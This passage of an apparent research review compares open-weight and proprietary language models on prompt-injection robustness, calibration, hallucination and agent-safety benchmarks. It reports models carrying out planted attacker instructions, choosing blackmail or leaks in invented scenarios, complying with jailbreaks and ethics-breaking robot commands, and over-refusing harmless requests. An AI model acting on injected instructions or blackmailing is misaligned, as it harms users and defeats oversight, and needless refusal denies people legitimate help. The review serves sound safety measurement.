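Capability predicted security better than size did. Models that scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index of agentic ability, which combines tests of computer tasks and customer service, tended to be less vulnerable. Bazinska and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at distinguishing the system's instructions from an outsider's. But the two highest-scoring models on the index, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model for its generation, ranked first.

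Proprietary models took the top places, though some of them run behind their providers' own filters. In the study's list of scores with reasoning switched on, where lower is better, 14 proprietary models average 0.34 and five open-weight models average 0.49. The proprietary scores range from 0.20 for Grok 4 to 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, isn't in that list. It scored 0.34, better than GPT-5.1 without reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning (0.36).

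### How consistent is the link with capability?

Other studies of agents find a weaker link with capability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. To count as a success, an attack had to make the agent do the harm and, in nearly all scenarios, give the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between models' success rates and their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was −0.31, which was not statistically significant.

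*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 end-to-end computing tasks, with instructions planted along the way. The attacks succeeded in 19.6 percent of runs on average. Across 16 of the models, attack success had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Those 16 did not include GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which are among the most capable models in the study.

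If the relationship is linear, correlations of this size mean capability accounts for only 8 to 10 percent of the variation between models. Both samples are small, so the true correlation in either study could be as strong as −0.7, or slightly positive. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, also found only an inconsistent link. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but not proportionally harder to attack.

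Results within model families conflict too. The b3 scores below are with reasoning, and lower is better throughout.

| Family | Study and measure | From smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Dziemian and colleagues, attack success | Haiku 1.3%, Sonnet 1.0%, Opus 0.5% |
| Claude 4 | Bazinska and colleagues, vulnerability score | Sonnet 0.25, Opus 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Bazinska and colleagues, vulnerability score | Flash-Lite 0.53, Flash 0.50, Pro 0.36 |
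| gpt-oss | Bazinska and colleagues, vulnerability score | 20B 0.45, 120B 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | Bazinska and colleagues, vulnerability score | nano 0.38, mini 0.31, GPT-5 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | Nguyen and colleagues, attack success | nano 8.4%, GPT-5 26.3% |
| Llama 3 | Nguyen and colleagues, attack success | 3B 29.9%, 8B 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 | Nguyen and colleagues, attack success | 12B 18.7%, 27B 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | Nguyen and colleagues, attack success | 14B 20.9%, 32B 25.7% |

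The larger model does better in most rows, but the results for GPT-5 point in opposite directions in the two studies. This may be because each b3 test depends on a single reply, while an agent in INFUSE has to work through a long task and can act on whatever it finds, so being thorough can also lead it to follow an attacker's instructions. Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-5 often mistook the planted instructions for legitimate steps in the job. It carried them out alongside the user's task, which it finished in 94 percent of the attacked runs.

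The raw gap in INFUSE is also small. By the published figures, attacks succeeded 20.2 percent of the time on average against the seven open-weight models, which have 3 to 32 billion parameters, and 19.2 percent against the 12 proprietary ones. The 1-point difference depends on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose 3.2 percent rate comes from runs that a spending limit cut short. Without that model, the proprietary average is 20.7 percent. If capability gave strong protection against planted instructions, attacks should have succeeded much more often against such small open-weight models.

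Dziemian and colleagues found open-weight models generally more vulnerable, but the order reverses for a pair of models with similar capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Kimi K2 both score around 85 percent on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

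### Which robustness gaps should shrink?

We can use these correlations to predict roughly how matching by capability would change the gap. Suppose the proprietary models in a benchmark are one standard deviation more capable than the open-weight ones, and lead by 0.8 standard deviations on each kind of robustness. If we treat rank correlations as ordinary ones, capability alone should produce a lead equal to the correlation, in standard deviations, and matching should remove that much of the 0.8.

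| Kind of robustness | Correlation used | Raw gap | Predicted adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on altered text (AdvGLUE) | 0.66 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Resistance to planted instructions | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Refusal under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 | 0.8 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

The accuracy gap between open-weight and proprietary models on altered text should therefore mostly disappear when the models are equally capable. This is the best supported of the three predictions, because the 2024 correlations agree with the newer results within model families. It applies to fixed sets of altered items, not to attacks tailored to each model.

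Controlling for capability should not shrink a gap in refusals much. The gap grows in the table, but that result relies on weak correlations from older open-weight models, and in the newer families refusals rise with size about as often as they fall. Any gap in benchmark results is more likely to come from differences in safety training or from the filters around a model.

The prediction for planted instructions is the least certain. The b3 results suggest a stronger correlation with capability than the 0.3 in the table, which would make the adjusted gap smaller. But the studies behind the 0.3 mix open-weight and proprietary models, so some of that correlation may come from proprietary developers' safety training. In that case, matching by capability would remove less of the gap than predicted.

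## Does calibration improve with capability?

A language model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. Calibration improves with capability on some measures and hardly at all on others, partly because one popular measure also improves with accuracy.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence. Suppose a group contains a share *f* of all the answers, the model's confidence in them is *c*, and a share *r* of them is right. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error is

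RMS calibration error = √(sum of f × (r − c)² over all groups)

Many studies use the expected calibration error instead, which averages the differences without squaring them:

expected calibration error = sum of f × |r − c| over all groups

The Brier score skips the grouping and compares confidence with the outcome of each answer, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

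Lower is better on all three. Within one group, a right answer contributes (1 − c)² to the Brier score and a wrong one contributes c², so the group's average is

r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c² = (r − c)² + r(1 − r)

The first term on the right is the calibration term. Its average over all the groups is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second term is the refinement term, which is small when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. A forecaster who announces the city's average chance of rain every morning has a calibration term of zero but a large refinement term, because her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

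Suppose model A is right 90 percent of the time and always states 80 percent confidence, while model B is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent.

| | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

Model A has a better Brier score than model B despite its worse calibration error, entirely because it is right more often. Its stated confidence would have to fall to about 51 percent before its Brier score became as bad as model B's.

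### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues found the same split among their open-weight chat models. They took each model's confidence from its token probabilities, meaning the probability it gave each answer option as the next piece of text. They then correlated each calibration measure with accuracy on the same questions, rather than with the capability score they used elsewhere. In the table, a positive correlation means that more accurate models did better on that measure.

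| Test | Brier score | RMS calibration error | RMS calibration error after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.955 | 0.201 | −0.082 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.992 | 0.479 | −0.070 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.834 | 0.386 | 0.310 |

Across models, the Brier score is almost a second measure of accuracy. Ren and colleagues still consider it suitable for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy stays about the same. Calibration error was much less correlated with accuracy, though on PIQA the correlation was stronger than chance would usually produce among 26 models. The last column shows the correlations after temperature tuning, which uses one adjustable setting to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Tuning removed any correlation on MMLU and PIQA.

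Ren and colleagues also report that RMS calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models. They don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If a base model's error were 10%, the chat model's would be 21.5% under the first reading and about 11.2% under the second.

A newer study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), found instead that post-training improved calibration in the Qwen3 family on all three of its measures. The two results may not conflict, because the studies measured different things. Tao and colleagues' token measure averages over the whole response, including the explanation. Their other two measures depend on what the model writes about its confidence, and a base model has not been trained to follow a request to write about its confidence.

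### Stated confidence on hard and easy questions

Tao and colleagues tested 80 open-weight and proprietary models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One of their measures is stated confidence, the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. On this measure, calibration clearly improves with size in the Qwen3 family.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
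| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 8 billion | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| 14 billion | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 32 billion | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.93 |

The last column suggests why. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy and calibration error add up to its average confidence. These models therefore seem to state about 90 percent confidence on average, whatever their size. The larger ones are better calibrated mainly because their accuracy is closer to 90 percent.

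Proprietary models show a similar pattern. Across 18 of them, the published scores for accuracy and calibration error had a rank correlation of −0.93. Accuracy therefore predicts calibration error on this test very well over a wide range of models. But as Tao and colleagues stress, high accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. GPT-4.1, for example, was slightly more accurate than Grok 3 but had more than twice the calibration error.

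This can create a large raw gap. Suppose every model states 90 percent confidence, and the proprietary models are right 80 percent of the time and the open-weight models 60 percent. Their calibration errors are then 0.10 and 0.30, although both groups state the same confidence.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. Their confidence changed less than their accuracy did, so they were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

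Two of the tests show that this can reverse the ranking of models. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, OpenAI's proprietary o3 was right 97 percent of the time and stated 82 percent confidence. The open-weight Llama 3.1 70B was right 38 percent of the time and stated 90 percent confidence. Calibration error was 0.15 for o3 and 0.52 for Llama. On reading questions from the SAT, both were right more than 90 percent of the time, but o3 stated only 76 percent confidence and Llama stated 86 percent. Calibration error was 0.22 for o3 and 0.10 for Llama. A benchmark of easy questions can therefore make a stronger model look less trustworthy just because it states lower confidence.

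Reasoning before answering also seems to improve calibration. Tao and colleagues found that it reduced calibration error within the Qwen3 family, even when it did not raise accuracy. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. The five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the six others. Some of that advantage may come from memory, since about 70 percent of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to draw on the official life tables used to score them.

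ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, also conclude that larger models and more reasoning bring better calibration. They tested 15 proprietary models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without having been in a particular place on a particular day. But they ranked the models by Brier score, so part of the advantage of the larger models could be accuracy.

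The results show that the Brier score can reflect more than accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7 percent of the time. If it had stated 82.7 percent confidence on every question, its Brier score would have been 0.827 × 0.173 ≈ 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, so its stated confidence must have been higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question was right only 70.5 percent of the time but had almost the same Brier score, 0.105.

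### Open-weight and proprietary models with similar accuracy

Stated confidence is closely tied to accuracy on hard tests, so a fair comparison needs models of about equal accuracy. Tao and colleagues' results include these seven models, which answered 77 to 80 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. A dash means that token probabilities were unavailable.

| Model | Group | Accuracy | Error, stated confidence | Error, token probabilities |
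|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Proprietary | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proprietary | 78.2% | 0.119 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Proprietary | 78.5% | 0.177 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.074 |
| o3-mini | Proprietary | 79.7% | 0.161 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open-weight | 78.4% | 0.112 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 78.7% | 0.131 | 0.158 |

When calibration is measured from the models' stated confidence, the two open-weight models have an average error of 0.12 and the five proprietary models 0.14. Two models are too few to establish that open-weight models are better calibrated, especially as the proprietary errors range from 0.08 to 0.18, but there is no sign of a proprietary advantage in these results.

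Michael and colleagues' results look much the same. Across the six question sets, calibration error averaged 0.15 for the seven proprietary models and 0.16 for the four open-weight ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest error at 0.067, followed by the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 at 0.073. Claude 3 Haiku, a small proprietary model from 2024, had the highest at 0.25.

Calibration again seems to differ more between developers than between open-weight and proprietary models. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) compared 12 leading models on chemistry questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8 percent of the time and had a calibration error of only 0.027. The proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 shared a fault, with confidence bunched near the maximum.

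### Is the deficit in knowledge or in abstaining?

A model can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested this with 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions told each model that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then marked each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or declined. The benchmark reports three figures:

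accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

Accuracy measures knowledge. The hallucination rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering in part, on the questions it didn't get right. The results for four proprietary models show how much the two can diverge. Some of the figures are approximate because they were calculated from the others.

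| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5, but it had a better index score because it declined to answer much more often.

Open-weight models trail proprietary ones most clearly in accuracy. Proprietary models took the top places in the original study and still held them in September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 led Artificial Analysis' current *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 67 percent. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose clearly with parameter count among open-weight models, which fits Li's finding that recall of obscure facts depends on size even in newer models. Matching models by size or factual knowledge should therefore remove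 much of the accuracy gap.

Hallucination rates don't separate open-weight from proprietary models as clearly. Larger open-weight models weren't consistently better at avoiding wrong answers. Llama 3.1 405B had a low hallucination rate and a better index score than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer open-weight model that is stronger on general tasks. Two other open-weight models with strong general scores, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2, had high hallucination rates, but so did the proprietary GPT-5. Open-weight models therefore seem to lag mainly in knowledge, though this conclusion is based on individual models rather than group averages.

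In Hu and colleagues' finance benchmark, proprietary and large open-weight models gave confident false answers about equally often when the figures needed for an answer were missing.

A low hallucination rate isn't proof of good calibration, however, and has to be read together with accuracy. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero and an index of zero, and that index would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on the September 2026 leaderboard, 1 percent, most likely because it declined almost every difficult question.

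Reasoning may affect abstention differently from stated confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test built from unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer. A model could learn to assign better probabilities to a list of options and still attempt a question that has no answer.

Adjusting hallucination rates for Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index would be partly circular, because AA-Omniscience is now one of the index's ten benchmarks.

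### Unequal access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token probabilities. Providers of proprietary models often hide them or reveal only a few. Tao and colleagues could get none for Claude or OpenAI's o-series models. Michael and colleagues got them for only one of the seven proprietary models they studied, GPT-4o, and only for the five most likely tokens at each step. They had to assign zero probability to any answer option outside those five.

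The service, not the licence, kept both studies from obtaining usable token probabilities for DeepSeek's open-weight models. A researcher could get these by running the weights on local hardware, but this is expensive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Stated confidence avoids the problem because it works for any model that produces text. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) made this point and distinguished stated confidence from confidence based on token probabilities. The two kinds of confidence behave differently. Among the models without special reasoning training in Michael and colleagues' study, 91 percent of the stated confidences on the age-at-death task were multiples of 5 percent, compared with fewer than 1 percent of token probabilities.

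Token probabilities also become hard to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Once the reasoning includes "the answer should be C", the model gives the token C a very high probability, even if the choice was close beforehand.

Mixing the two kinds of confidence can change which model looks better. In the table of similarly accurate models, Llama 4 Maverick is better calibrated than GPT-4.1 by stated confidence (0.131 versus 0.176, where lower is better) but worse by token probabilities (0.158 versus 0.074). A study that used token probabilities for the open-weight model and stated confidence for the proprietary one would give Maverick a small lead (0.158 versus 0.176) that depends on the choice of method.

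*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compared several kinds of confidence across proprietary and open-weight models. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, had the lowest calibration error, 0.180, when its confidence was taken from token probabilities. That result isn't evidence that it is better calibrated than a proprietary model that stated its confidence as a written number, because the two confidence measures differ.

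In two of the main studies, Ren and colleagues used token probabilities from open-weight models, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues used stated confidence from proprietary ones. Because the methods differ, subtracting one set of results from the other would not give a meaningful calibration gap.

Repeated sampling is a third option, and it can be used the same way on open-weight and proprietary models because it needs no access to a model's internals. The researcher asks the same question several times and uses the share of matching answers as the confidence. Tao and colleagues tried this on Qwen3 with ten extra answers per question. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for token probabilities and 0.23 for stated confidence. The extra answers require roughly eleven times as much computation as asking once.

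## Does the gap survive when models are matched?

Few studies directly compare equally capable open-weight and proprietary models. The studies that come closest suggest that proprietary models often still refuse harmful requests more often, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which models are compared.

### Seventy-two models in charge of a hospital robot

One of the largest raw gaps comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), which tested 72 language models controlling a robot in a simulated hospital room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. The robot had 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking something up. Each model got a description of the room and one instruction, and could either send the robot commands or refuse.

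The test has 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories such as stealing supplies, invading privacy and delaying an emergency response. One tells the robot to ignore a sounding alarm, and another tells it to give a patient medication labelled for someone else. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses that broke at least one.

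The median violation rate was 23.7 percent for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8 percent for the 46 open-weight models, a difference of 49 points. The means, calculated from the published figures for each model family, are about 28 and 69 percent. Meta's Llama family makes up 17 of the 46 open-weight models and averages 80.7 percent. Excluding it lowers the open-weight mean to about 62 percent and narrows the gap between the means from 41 points to 34, so Llama accounts for only a small part of the gap.

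A model could get a low violation rate by refusing everything, so Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each instruction as a harmless one and counted how often models refused those too. Models wrongly refused 11.9 percent of the harmless instructions on average, and the rank correlation between wrongful refusals and violations was only −0.10. Blanket refusal therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap. Some proprietary models did refuse far more than the average, including Gemini 2.5 Flash (46.3 percent) and Claude Opus 4.6 (33.5 percent). Among the seven Claude models, those with fewer violations nearly always refused more harmless instructions.

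The choice of judge is another possible source of bias, because OpenAI's models also wrote the instructions. But bias towards OpenAI's models wouldn't explain why the Claude and Gemini models had lower average violation rates than the GPT models.

### Adjusting for release date and size

Newer models broke the rules less often in both groups. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.40 among proprietary models and −0.46 among open-weight ones. The two trend lines are roughly parallel, with the proprietary line lower throughout, so a large gap remains between models released at about the same time. One exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo, a proprietary model from January 2024, whose violation rate of 93.3 percent was about as high as those of the worst open-weight models.

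However, matching models by release date only roughly matches them by capability. The open-weight models in this study start at 0.6 billion parameters, so the proprietary models were probably more capable at each date. That difference could explain some of the gap between the trend lines.

Nakao and Takemoto also fitted a mixed-effects model to 45 of the open-weight models, with terms for size, release date and model family. Converted to percentages, the result is

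predicted violation rate = 69.2 − 10.5 × size − 13.0 × date

Size and date are measured in standard deviations from the average for these 45 models. Size is on a logarithmic scale, so each standard deviation multiplies the number of parameters by the same factor. A model one standard deviation larger than average should have a violation rate 10.5 points lower than an average-sized model from the same date. A model one standard deviation newer than another of the same size should have a rate 13 points lower.

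These results show that larger and newer open-weight models are safer on this test, but they can't show how much of the gap is explained by model size. The regression contains no proprietary models because their developers don't publish parameter counts. It also leaves out DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest open-weight model in the study, because it was the only model from its family.

The formula does give a rough idea of how large an open-weight model would have to be to match the proprietary median. At average size, a model one standard deviation newer than average has a predicted rate of 69.2 − 13.0 = 56.2 percent. To reach 23.7 percent, it would also have to be

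(56.2 − 23.7) / 10.5 ≈ 3.1

standard deviations larger. If one standard deviation were a fourfold difference in size, the model would need more than 70 times as many parameters as the average one. Some proprietary models may be that large, but the group also includes cheaper, presumably smaller ones such as Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Size therefore probably explains part of the gap and not all of it. This is a rough guess, because it extends a straight line well beyond most of the models used to fit it.

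With a capability score in place of size, Nakao and Takemoto could have included all 72 models and estimated an adjusted gap.

Their one closely matched comparison included only open-weight models. It paired 14 models that had received extra medical training with the general models they came from. The violation rate fell in only half the pairs, and the average fall of 3.4 points was well within the range expected by chance. More medical knowledge evidently doesn't make a model follow medical ethics more reliably.

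They also added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with violation rates above 80 percent. The average rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent, so a standing instruction of this kind could explain little of the gap.

### Capability and the behaviour of agents

In their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, which used partial rank correlations, Wang and colleagues did measure capability in both groups. They tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and averaged the two standardised scores. They compared this average with three kinds of behaviour in up to 22 models from nine developers. Later they expanded the set to 41 models from 12 developers and repeated two of the three comparisons.

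| Behaviour | Test | Correlation with capability, first set | Correlation with capability, expanded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks | 40 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop | +0.60 | Not repeated |
| Avoiding misaligned acts | 100 decisions in invented scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak information | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Refusal under attack | 50 forbidden requests, each with three published jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |

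More capable models were clearly better at completing tasks. In the first set they also seemed more likely to blackmail someone or leak information, but the 95 percent range for that correlation (−0.85 to +0.09) includes zero. Among the 19 models added later, the correlation was +0.07. The link between capability and refusal under attack was stronger in the expanded set, though that change could also be due to chance.

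Capability therefore can't explain much of a proprietary lead on either safety test. Even a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation between models, if the relationship is linear. Matching models by capability would slightly narrow a gap in refusals and, if the negative correlation is real, slightly widen a gap in avoiding misaligned acts.

The gap can remain large when models have nearly equal capability scores. Among three such models, OpenAI's proprietary o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99 percent of its decisions, xAI's proprietary Grok 4.3 in 70 percent, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 in 19 percent. However, the two proprietary models also differed by 29 points.

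Neither MMLU nor GPQA tests planning or tool use, so models that match on this capability score may still differ in ability as agents.

### Four matched pairs

Wang and colleagues didn't calculate a gap between open-weight and proprietary models, but their published scores make it possible to work one out as an illustration. They list results for 18 models on two tests of agents:

- **AgentHarm** gives the model harmful tasks with several steps. The safety score is 1 minus the average share of each task that the model completes.
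- **InjecAgent** plants an attacker's instructions in the information that a tool returns. The score is the share of valid replies in which the model doesn't follow them.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. Ten of the 18 models are proprietary and seven are open-weight. The status of the last, Mistral-Large, is unclear because Mistral has published the weights of only some versions, and the paper doesn't specify which version it used. The raw gap is 0.05 on AgentHarm and 0.29 on InjecAgent without Mistral-Large, or 0.09 and 0.26 if it is counted as open-weight.

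The proprietary models average 54 percent on GPQA, compared with 42 percent for the seven open-weight models. The table below pairs models with similar developer-reported GPQA scores. Each gap is the proprietary score minus the open-weight score, so a positive gap means the proprietary model scored higher.

| Open-weight model (GPQA) | Proprietary model (GPQA) | AgentHarm gap | InjecAgent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
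| Mixtral-8x22B (33.2%) | Claude 3 Haiku (33.3%) | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (46.7%) | Nova Pro (46.9%) | −0.03 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (50.0%) | GPT-4.1 nano (50.3%) | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (59.1%) | GPT-4o (53.6%) | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| **Average** | | **0.11** | **0.25** |

Matching models on capability barely changes the InjecAgent gap and doesn't shrink the AgentHarm gap. But each average depends mostly on one pair of models, so these results are only weak evidence that capability doesn't explain the gaps. Without Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku, the average AgentHarm gap becomes −0.05, a small lead for the open-weight models. Without Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 nano, the average InjecAgent gap halves to 0.13.

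The choice of matched model matters just as much. The open-weight Qwen2.5 72B scored 49.1 percent on GPQA, so it would also be a reasonable match for GPT-4.1 nano. Using it in place of Llama 3.3 lowers the average gap from 0.25 to 0.10 on InjecAgent and from 0.11 to 0.06 on AgentHarm.

Some of Claude 3 Haiku's large lead over Mixtral may come from refusing too readily. In a separate check, it refused 60 percent of harmless requests that merely looked harmful, by far the highest rate of any model tested. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the list, has the highest score, 0.89, but it may have tried some of the tasks and failed.

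InjecAgent has a similar problem with invalid replies. Llama 3.1 70B produced a valid reply in only 208 of 300 tests, and the score ignores the other 92. Counting every invalid reply as safe would reduce the proprietary models' average lead across the original four pairs from 0.25 to 0.18, and counting every one as a successful attack would leave it at 0.25.

Regression can use all 17 models whose status is clear. With GPQA as the measure of capability, the AgentHarm score rises by 0.0013 for each GPQA point and the InjecAgent score by 0.0030. The proprietary average on GPQA is 12 points higher, so the adjusted gaps are

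AgentHarm: 0.051 − 0.0013 × 12 ≈ 0.04

InjecAgent: 0.290 − 0.0030 × 12 ≈ 0.25

Both estimates have a standard error of about 0.1, even if we treat models from the same developer as independent. The AgentHarm gap is therefore indistinguishable from zero. The InjecAgent gap is better supported, but three of the seven open-weight models are Llamas, and all three score between 0.31 and 0.35. Without them, the raw InjecAgent gap falls from 0.29 to 0.13.

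### Open-weight models near the top of safety rankings

Open-weight models have ranked near the top of several safety benchmarks, so publishing the weights does not always go with weak safety training. On b3, for example, Kimi K2 Thinking resisted attacks better than some leading proprietary models.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) measured how often 12 models behaved unsafely when acting as agents over several turns. The Claude models did best, followed by Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.1, which beat several proprietary models. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B did worst, but the proprietary Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also in the least safe group. The researchers conclude that openness alone doesn't explain how safe a model is.

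GLM-5.1 also did well in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), another multi-turn test of agents, where it shared the lead with OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.3 Codex. The score depends on carrying out harmless changes as well as avoiding unsafe ones, so an agent can't do well just by refusing to act. Two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Seed 2.0 Lite, scored near zero on most of the test.

The ranking can also depend on a single part of a benchmark. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected scores from HELM Safety, a set of five safety tests run by Stanford University. The overall scores were close together, but those on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, were not.

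| Model | Group | Overall score | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Proprietary | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | Proprietary | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The proprietary models lead by about 0.04 overall and 0.17 on HarmBench. But the lead comes entirely from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The other two proprietary models average 0.53 on HarmBench, slightly below the two open-weight models' average of 0.57. Llama 4 Maverick scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it was far behind GPT-5 on the Epoch index.

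Some open-weight models can do well even if the average gap is large. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in a December 2026 comparison of how leading models behave as agents, but that gap is not adjusted for general capability.

### GLM-5.2 and proprietary models of similar capability

Closely matched open-weight and proprietary models are now much easier to find than when the first benchmarks appeared. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated on December 3 that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models.

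In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a fairly close comparison, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model released that June. CAISI estimated overall capability by combining results from many benchmarks, using the same general approach as the Epoch index. GLM-5.2 was about level overall with GPT-5.2, a proprietary model from December 2025, and about level on cyber tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute reports the same match with Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

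However, the match depends on the benchmark. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, a newer proprietary model, show that a match on GPQA alone can be very misleading.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 75.3% | 87.1% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% |
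| ExploitBench (developing cyber attacks) | 21.4% | 38.1% |

The two models are equally capable by GPQA, but GLM-5.2 is 19 points behind on PortBench, a private test that CAISI built. A comparison of how safely the two behave as agents should use a test like PortBench to measure capability, because GPQA scores are bunched near the top and don't measure how well a model carries out long tasks.

On safety, CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 vary by type of test:

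- **Planted instructions:** None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for stronger attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American proprietary ones.
- **Openly malicious cyber requests:** GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a jailbreak.
- **Cyber tasks without an openly malicious purpose:** GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop an attack in the ten tasks CAISI used.
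- **Sensitive biology questions:** GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

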